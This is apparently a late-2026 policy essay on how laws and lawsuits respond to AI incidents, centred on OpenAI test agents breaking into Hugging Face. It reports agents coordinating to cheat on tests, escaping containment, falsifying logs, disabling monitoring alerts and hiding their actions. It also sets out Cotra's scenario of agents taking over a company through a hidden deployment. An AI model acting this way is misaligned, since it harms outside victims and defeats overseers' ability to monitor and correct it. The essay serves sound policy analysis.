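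A failed attack can go unnoticed for years. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo. It used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the authorities did not learn the cause until after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

If governments and companies gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, there may be no single incident to report. An agent that was good at hiding its actions would not produce a reported incident either. The known cases come from agents that got caught, so they are a poor guide to how well the most capable agents could conceal what they do.

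After a vivid agent incident, lawmakers may focus only on how it happened. A law that addresses only the break-in could improve sandboxes and monitoring but leave biological risk unchanged. A year without serious agent incidents would not show that biological risk had fallen.

### A major warning or ordinary negligence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, considers the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, an incident serious enough to signal a larger danger but small enough to recover from. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was one agent editing a test or finding an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days, and some risked failing their own task to help the others. Cotra wrote that, compared with the earlier cases, this felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

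Cotra expects the takeover to begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden deployment and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company built more capable models and gave them more of its work, the hidden agents would recruit those models. By the time the agents controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on its systems. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to take the first step by about the end of February 2027. She also fears that later groups of agents will hide better, so there may be no other warning as clear as this one.

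Critics such as Kate Klonick see the incident as ordinary negligence, and mainly as evidence about OpenAI's management. On this view, any capable system given an impossible task and a way out might have done something similar, and talk of a takeover distracts from a company's failure to control a dangerous test.

Negligence explains the escape well, because a leaky sandbox makes one likely. The escape alone is therefore weak evidence for Cotra's view. Negligence is a much worse explanation for why hundreds of agents recognised a limit, discussed it and crossed it together. This surprised nearly everyone, including Cotra, and an event that no theory predicted does not favour any theory merely by being surprising. But large-scale cheating was more likely if training had rewarded cheating than if bad management was the only problem.

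The claim of "more than halfway" is much weaker. It is an impression of how far agents' behaviour has moved, not a probability, and the remaining steps could be far harder than those already taken. Analysts could quantify the remaining safeguards at Davis-Besse, but nobody can do this for a takeover. The scenario also requires agents to deceive people successfully for months, and the agents in July showed only weak signs of trying to.

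OpenAI found that its models could be far less likely to attack infrastructure in a customer's setup, which supports both sides. The finding is reassuring about the products people buy, but less so about Cotra's scenario, which starts in internal research. Developers there are more likely to run unfinished models with safeguards removed.

Even if negligence caused the July incident, that is not a reason to treat it as minor. Negligence contributed to the sump problem at Davis-Besse, where the owner had failed to remove debris, and the NRC did not lower the score for that reason. A catastrophe involving AI agents would probably also require somebody to ignore an alert or restart a test too soon, and the July incident is evidence that a leading developer can do both.

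The two views differ most over what the agents would have done with a better opportunity. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to test whether misbehaving agents would have gone further in other circumstances, by running the same models in similar situations and by removing parts of the training data to see what changes. Such tests would be closer than anything now available to the NRC's method, which scores an event by what could have followed. Outsiders could not run them on the model behind most of the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

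## AI rules already adopted after scandals and accidents

Governments have already made rules after AI scandals involving faked voices and images, chatbots and driverless cars. None of these rules followed an attack by agents like the one on Hugging Face. But some are old enough to have produced results, and the effects of some newer ones will be easier to measure than others.

### The fake Biden call

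In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had commissioned the call. Less than three weeks later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, released a ruling on AI voices.

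The FCC could act quickly because it did not need a new law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", in most cases by requiring the recipient's consent. The FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), confirmed that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial.

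The FCC had also started work before the scandal. It opened an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general sent comments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024). The FCC's chair proposed the ruling a week after the fake Biden call, so the call probably affected the ruling's timing more than its content.

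It is unclear how much the ruling added to existing law. The Biden call was a recording, so the old limits on prerecorded calls may have covered it regardless of how the voice was made. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID rather than for using an AI voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate.

The FCC's ruling gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for suing callers. But Jon Polly, a security specialist quoted in ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices* (2024), expected that people who received such calls would find enforcement difficult. Complaints are also a poor measure of the ruling's effect, because people may not recognize a convincing fake voice.

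### Intimate deepfakes and the 48-hour rule

In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, said the pictures stayed up for months until his office contacted the company. He introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about 19 months after the pictures appeared.

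The Act makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. Platforms that host users' content must also remove such an image, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

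The removal duty fits Berry's case well, because the platform's delay prolonged the harm. The victim does not have to show who made the picture or how. But the duty does not stop people from making such pictures, and it probably does not cover an app that generates images without hosting them.

Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would delete lawful images to be safe. The 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check a request, and the Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith.

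The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. Just before the deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Meta, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) invites the public to report platforms that fail to act and lists a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

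Those reports can help the FTC find platforms that ignore requests, but they cannot show what share of all requests platforms meet in time or how many lawful images platforms remove by mistake. The Act does not require platforms to publish either figure, so outsiders will struggle to judge the law's benefit and burden.

### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and later campaigned for a California bill, SB 243. Legislators introduced it in January 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, about 20 months after Setzer's death. The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025) attributes the law to several suicides by young people.

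SB 243 covers chatbots that offer human-like social interaction. Since 1 January 2026, operators have had to tell users they are talking to a machine and follow a protocol for conversations about suicide, which includes referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. The law also lets injured users sue operators.

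The protocol addresses the danger more directly than the disclosure does. A reminder that a chatbot is not human helps only users who have forgotten that, and a lonely teenager may know it and still depend on the chatbot. SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) notes that technology companies and some child protection groups opposed the bill, and that some of those groups thought late amendments had made it too weak.

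Operators must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. This duty is among those that phase in as late as 1 July 2027, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), so the state does not yet have the data the law was supposed to provide.

Even then, the main figure operators will report, the number of times they referred users to crisis services, will be hard to interpret. It will rise if more users are in distress, if chatbots get better at recognising distress, or if more people use chatbots. It also leaves out every conversation in which the chatbot failed to recognise distress.

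### Grok and the EU ban

Early in 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused worldwide outrage by producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. The scandal was probably the main reason the EU passed a ban on AI "nudification" that year. The ban began to apply on 2 December.

The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, before the outrage, to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament added the ban to their version, a step described in the Parliament's publication *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the ban on 7 May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the agreement to the outrage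 over Grok.

The timing supports that link, though it cannot prove what persuaded each negotiator. But apps for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, and a 2024 EU directive had already required member states to make sharing such deepfakes a crime. Supporters of a ban also happened to have a bill that was likely to pass quickly, because the EU wanted to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems before they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In Kingdon's terms, this unrelated deadline opened a policy window for addressing the problem that the scandal had brought to attention.

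The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems sold for nudification and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. A ban limited to purpose-built apps would have missed Grok, the general chatbot involved in the scandal. Regulators and courts still have to decide which measures are reasonable.

By 5 December the ban had applied for only three days, too short for anyone to have measured its effect. The same package gave companies up to 16 more months to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Those rules cover areas such as hiring, policing and border control, where a person may never learn that an AI system treated them unfairly.

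### Crash reports for driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

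Arizona suspended Uber's tests within days, but no federal rule followed until June 2021. Other crashes had happened by then, including several involving Tesla's Autopilot, so the Tempe death was not the only trigger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, generally within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends Standing General Order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

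Before the order, NHTSA learned of such crashes haphazardly, from journalists, the police or companies that volunteered the information. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reported crashes involving automated systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems from mid-June to the end of 2025. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the agency's contact with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

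This is good evidence that the reports gave regulators information they could use, though it comes from the agency itself. Nobody can say how many of those defects the agency would have found anyway from news stories and complaints.

The reports are much less useful for judging how safe the cars are. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company with more crashes may simply have more cars. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that manufacturers report miles driven with automation switched on. In April 2026 it closed that recommendation as "unacceptable action", its label for an inadequate response (NTSB, 2026). NHTSA is considering a permanent rule that would require companies to report fleet sizes and mileage, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying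 crash reporting requirements*.

Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers may not hear about a crash unless the owner contacts them. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said Tesla's large number of reported crashes was not a fair reason to judge its system worse, since Tesla was much better at reporting them (Fortune, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer*, 2026).

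The opposite problem is that a duty to report what a company knows gives it little reason to find out more. For example, Ford's BlueCruise system was in use in two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Consumer Reports (2026), citing the NTSB's investigation, told NHTSA that Ford learned of the first from a social media post two weeks later and of the second a month later, when investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to improve the system but had not designed the collection to detect crashes.

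In late 2024 one of President-elect Trump's transition teams recommended scrapping NHTSA's crash-reporting order, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). NHTSA kept the order but amended it in April 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) allows five days to report the most serious crashes and excludes some that cause less than $1,000 of damage. The amended order expires after three years unless NHTSA extends it.

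Regulators required crash reports long before they began work on standards. NHTSA announced only in March 2026 that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving, almost five years after the first reporting order and eight years after the Tempe crash. In June the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft required manufacturers to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. The crash reports helped regulators find defects in particular cars, but without mileage, regulators could not use them to determine what crash rate a standard should require.

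### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

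Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its early reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. The reporting order had not ensured that Cruise would report honestly, but it allowed the government to penalize the company when it didn't. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

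In May 2026, Waymo's driverless cars entered closed construction zones on freeways. There was no crash, but the company paused freeway rides and issued a recall. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the recall report described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo later resumed the rides.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of the attempt spread widely. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman who said the incidents had recurred despite corrective measures taken after May. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in other states too.

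Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the Burlingame incident. NHTSA's reporting order defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies do not have to report a near miss under it, even one as serious as a car driving at speed towards road workers. Such an incident would not appear in the federal crash data. NHTSA can still use information about near misses from other sources, such as Waymo's recall report.

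The bar could make some passengers less safe if they switch to ordinary taxis, since Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But that figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles and does not establish how safe its cars are near freeway construction. The DMV restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, and will lift the bar once Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. That makes the decision much easier to correct than most of the post-accident rules described earlier.

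### Visible harms and hidden failures

The table compares the six measures. The delays run from a prominent triggering event, although several of the rules had more than one trigger.

| Measure | Delay | Main requirement | Evidence of effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall ruling | Under three weeks | Treat AI voices as artificial voices | The fine for the fake Biden call rested on other rules |
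| Take It Down Act | 19 months, plus a year for platforms | Remove intimate images within 48 hours | The law requires no public count of removals |
| SB 243 | About 20 months | Disclosure and a suicide protocol | Annual reports have not begun |
| EU nudification ban | About 11 months until it applied | Keep such systems off the market | Too new to measure |
| Crash-reporting order | 39 months after Tempe | Report certain crashes | Seven investigations and seven recalls in about a year |
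| Waymo freeway bar | Six days | No driverless freeway rides | Rides stopped, but the DMV had not approved a fix |

The two fastest measures came from agencies that already had the necessary powers. Neither agency was careless, since the FCC had been studying AI calls for months and the DMV had already tried milder restrictions on Waymo.

Narrow rules work best when the victim can recognise the harm. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows it is fake, and the FTC can check whether the platform removed it in time. Neither needs to understand how the image generator works. Narrow rules also place little burden on other uses of AI, but they apply only to harms that somebody has already noticed.

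Chatbots and driver-assistance systems are harder to regulate because outsiders often see only the result. A family may not have the chatbot conversations that preceded a teenager's death, and police may need the manufacturer's data to establish whether a crashed car's automation was on. The company often controls the best evidence but may not have kept it. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires Level 2 systems to record data in a crash, so manufacturers often lack the information they must report under the reporting order.

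Agent failures have more in common with these cases than with deepfakes. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in July but could not tell which model was responsible, and only OpenAI had the records of its agents' earlier message boards. A reporting rule for agents would work better if it also required companies to keep logs and measure how much they use their agents. It would also need to cover near misses. A rule that applied only after damage to an outsider would not have covered the message boards of May and June, just as the federal definition of a crash excludes a Waymo that enters a construction zone and hits nobody.

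## What lawmakers and courts have done about agent incidents

By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response. Its members had introduced several bills and held a hearing. A legal advocacy group and the state of California had sued OpenAI. Some of the proposals were older than the break-in, and the best-known bill would probably not have applied to it.

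### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. Its requirements would apply only to companies that offered such a system to others and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

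Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of learning about it. DHS could then order a company to restrict the system or shut it down, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider but would have to comply in the meantime. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

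The bill covers four kinds of incident. In the first three, a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The fourth is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Only the fourth requires harm, so the bill would cover many near misses that California's definition leaves out.

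But under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, pointed out that an identical event apparently would not trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others; the research model behind most of the attack had never been on sale.

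Lawyers could dispute the first point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents running code on another company's servers were plainly outside one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could decide either way. Even a favourable decision would bring only the small minority of agents that ran on a released model under the bill.

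Even if the bill had covered the attack, it would have done little to stop the attack, because OpenAI's staff could already shut the tests down. The 15-day reporting limit would have made no difference, since OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack a day after it realised its agents were responsible. The bill might have been more useful in May, when agents in training first reached the internet through the same package service. The exclusion for tests might not have applied then, because training is arguably not testing. If the bill had also covered unreleased models, and if OpenAI had recognised the escape as a loss of control, DHS could have received a report about a month before the attack.

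In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), however, the sponsors claimed that the bill addresses the problems behind both the break-in and the Commerce Department's June restrictions on two Anthropic models. The claim about the restrictions is also doubtful. Roll Call reported that, according to Anthropic, the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. A person bypassing a safeguard does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of covered incident.

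The dates help explain the poor fit. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face shut out the last of the agents that same day, and neither company had yet disclosed the break-in. Lieu and Moran had almost certainly designed the bill for products already in use. They cited the break-in when they introduced the bill ten days later, attaching an existing remedy to a new problem, as Kingdon would have expected.

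A shutdown requirement may still be worth having. It would add little burden for companies that can already switch their systems off, and it could matter a great deal for a company that could not. A shutdown order could also cause harm, such as by disabling a system that a hospital or power company relied on, and the bill requires DHS to consider that danger when it writes the rules. The bill also exempts companies' unpublished reports from freedom of information laws, so researchers who want to count agent incidents might learn nothing from them.

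In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January. Lieu will then be in a better position to revive it, because Democrats will control the House and he will hold the fourth-highest post in their leadership, caucus chair, to which they elected him on 18 November.

### Standards for the organisations that use agents

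The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, aims to help businesses and federal agencies find dangerous agents inside their own networks (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). An employee may have started such an agent, or it may have arrived inside another company's software.

The two introduced the bill on 9 September. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to publish security standards for agents. The standards would cover how to check what agents do, test their reliability and keep logs that nobody can alter (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Organisations would also keep an up-to-date inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies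 bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

An inventory would not have helped OpenAI, which knew it was running the agents but misjudged what they were doing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without one. Logs that agents could not alter would have been more useful, because agents in the July attack falsified some of the records that investigators relied on. Such logs would have helped more with diagnosing the attack than with preventing it.

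The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and the internet company GoDaddy. Companies that sell network security could gain customers from new standards, though that does not make the standards a bad idea. Because the standards are mostly voluntary and NIST can revise them, the burden is light and mistakes would be fairly easy to correct. The bill addresses problems more like the Replit deletion and the hundreds of file losses described earlier than like the break-in.

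Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had drafted a proposal on agents before the break-in; DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) dates it to 29 June. The draft includes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents and common technical standards to make online services more accessible to them, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Much of it concerns competition and consumer choice. The draft now appears in lists of bills meant to deal with rogue agents, although a registry of products on sale would not have affected OpenAI's internal test.

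### Making developers pay

By 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A Taiwanese news report outlines the main provisions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A company operating an agent would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could bring cases.

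It is unclear how existing law applies to the attack. Most criminal hacking laws require intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that a victim might still be able to sue for negligence or under product liability law, and that regulators might use laws against deceptive business practices. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also found that there may be no clear-cut answer.

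Of the three bills, this one fits the July events best. OpenAI knew its models could hack, because the test was designed to measure how well they did it. The outcome of a case would depend on whether it was reasonable to restart the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the package service. The bill would not require anyone to decide whether bad containment or bad training was the root cause, since a company could be liable for failing to guard against either.

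It is harder to say whether the threat of liability would have prevented the attack. Liability seems to have made large oil companies more careful, and OpenAI is also a large company with much to lose. But the staff who handled the June alert did not understand what they were seeing, and a penalty would change that only if it led managers to train people and set clear rules for stopping a run.

The bill could also discourage useful tests. A company that measures its model's hacking ability creates evidence that it knew about the danger. The words "should have known" reduce but do not remove the advantage of staying ignorant, and a small developer might decide that it is safer not to test. Congress could address this by treating careful testing as one of the reasonable precautions.

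Hawley had promoted liability for AI companies well before the break-in. In autumn 2025 he and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could sue (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. On 7 October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed another liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Hugging Face was such a third party, since it had no part in OpenAI's test.

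### The Senate hearing

On 10 August, twenty-nine House Democrats sent letters calling for hearings and asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their systems had escaped, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026). Hawley held a hearing on 30 September in the Senate subcommittee he chairs. He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify.

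The senators heard the later, better-supported account of the attack. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reported that Chris Painter, the president of METR, called the hack "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to hide their cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, recommended independent tests throughout a model's development and closer monitoring. He also wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, because monitoring depends on it. He said one OpenAI model had already produced reasoning that people could not fully understand.

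Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette said that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. His evidence points to helping likely victims defend themselves, a remedy that none of the three bills emphasises. Better defences would work against an escaped agent as well as a criminal using one.

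Several senators worried that stricter rules would let China get ahead. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", and Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, was unlikely to let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy.

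Gallego's reply is sensible but incomplete, because a government can restrict what its citizens use while letting its laboratories take risks. A stronger reply is that none of the three bills would pause anything. Shutdown controls, reliable logs and payment for damage might slow a developer a little, and anyone making the China argument would have to show that this small delay does more harm than the incidents these measures prevent. The argument is stronger against a halt in development, which some witnesses came closer to supporting.

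### Obstacles in Congress

Support for regulation crosses party lines but is not yet strong enough to pass a law. Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Sabin reports that in early September, American officials were urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI.

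On 19 November members of the House announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which cited the break-in as a reason for its work. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, and Moran is one of its three chairs. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers soon after an incident. A caucus cannot make rules or compel anyone to testify, but fast and competent briefings could reduce the chance that lawmakers act on a wrong first explanation.

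The largest dispute is over how a federal law would affect state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill from Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would stop states from adding requirements that AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It grew out of a draft they published in June, before the break-in. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. A weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws could leave safety rules weaker than if Congress had done nothing.

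### Two lawsuits

Courts can act without waiting for new laws. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

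The order would mostly repeat what the law already forbids, but OpenAI could be held in contempt of court if its agents did it again. LASST may first have to persuade the judge that it has a right to sue, since its own computers were not attacked.

California's case is broader. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November after an investigation that began in September. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about safety, and that the way it develops models is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community as a whole. The state claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

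California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This is one side's account, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. If the figures are right, though, the company that has published the most about this attack left about two thirds of the incidents out of its public disclosures.

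Bonta also cites a report from early October in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the 44 incidents that METR collected earlier, no agent had effectively disabled a monitor. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

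The fines may not matter much. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities that California is suing. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, the fines would total $3.5 million. They could be far higher if the court counted every customer who was misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to change how it operates. An order to change how OpenAI operates could come closest to a rule about containment, but it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires without any accepted standard.

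### The European Commission

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month over their agents' escapes. Since 2 August the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

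These powers came into force about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the Act altogether. If they are right, the European law, much like the AI Kill Switch Act, would not cover a model that does its damage before anyone sells it.

### The diagnosis behind each measure

Each measure assumes something about what went wrong, and the table matches these assumptions to the competing explanations of the break-in.

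| Measure | Main diagnosis | Older than the break-in? | Would it have changed the July events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Models act against their developers | The draft predates its disclosure | Probably not: it leaves out tests and unreleased models |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Weak containment by organisations using agents | No earlier version is known | Probably not, but better logs would have helped investigators |
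| AI Agent Accountability Act | No clear liability | Hawley proposed a related bill in 2025 | Possibly, by making OpenAI more careful |
| Warner's draft | Users cannot tell which agents to trust | Yes | No |
| LASST's lawsuit | No consequences for unauthorised access | It uses an existing law | No, but an order could deter a repeat |
| California's lawsuit | Weak containment and misleading safety claims | It uses existing laws | No, but an order could change later tests |
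| Commission's investigations | Weak containment | The powers were already due to begin | No: the powers began in August |

None of these measures deals mainly with training that rewards cheating, which OpenAI thinks was part of the cause. In his complaint, Bonta accuses the company of training models that cheat and deceive, so a court order might cover such training. Lawmakers may have avoided the subject because they do not know what to require. No outsider has examined how OpenAI trained the research model, and inspectors have no accepted test for whether a training run rewarded cheating.

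Kate Klonick asked for an independent audit of the environments in which companies test their models, but none of the three main bills would require one.

### The case for investigating first

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, wants Congress to investigate the incidents as a step towards regulation. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, argues that the government must evaluate the systemic failures behind them. A week later, Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, added that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as the models that companies release. The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover these internal uses.

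The record so far supports an official investigation. OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. Altman could turn down the Senate because it had only invited him. California, which could issue a subpoena, learned of dozens of incidents the public hadn't heard about. A congressional committee can also issue subpoenas, and the long House inquiry into the 737 MAX led to a better-targeted law.

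The main objection is that attention may fade before an investigation ends. Ohm told the senators that they could not wait years for a complete system of AI governance. Nobody knows how long the present policy window will last. Without an agency that regularly investigates such incidents, each inquiry has to start from scratch.

But Congress can fix a definition without settling the dispute over motives. Developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour, so there is good reason not to make them report every test event. The AI Kill Switch Act could keep that exemption for events that stay inside the test environment and end it once an agent gets out. Together with a clause covering unreleased models, this change would make the bill cover the July attack, whichever explanation of it turns out to be right.

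## Waiting for accidents compared with regulating ahead of them

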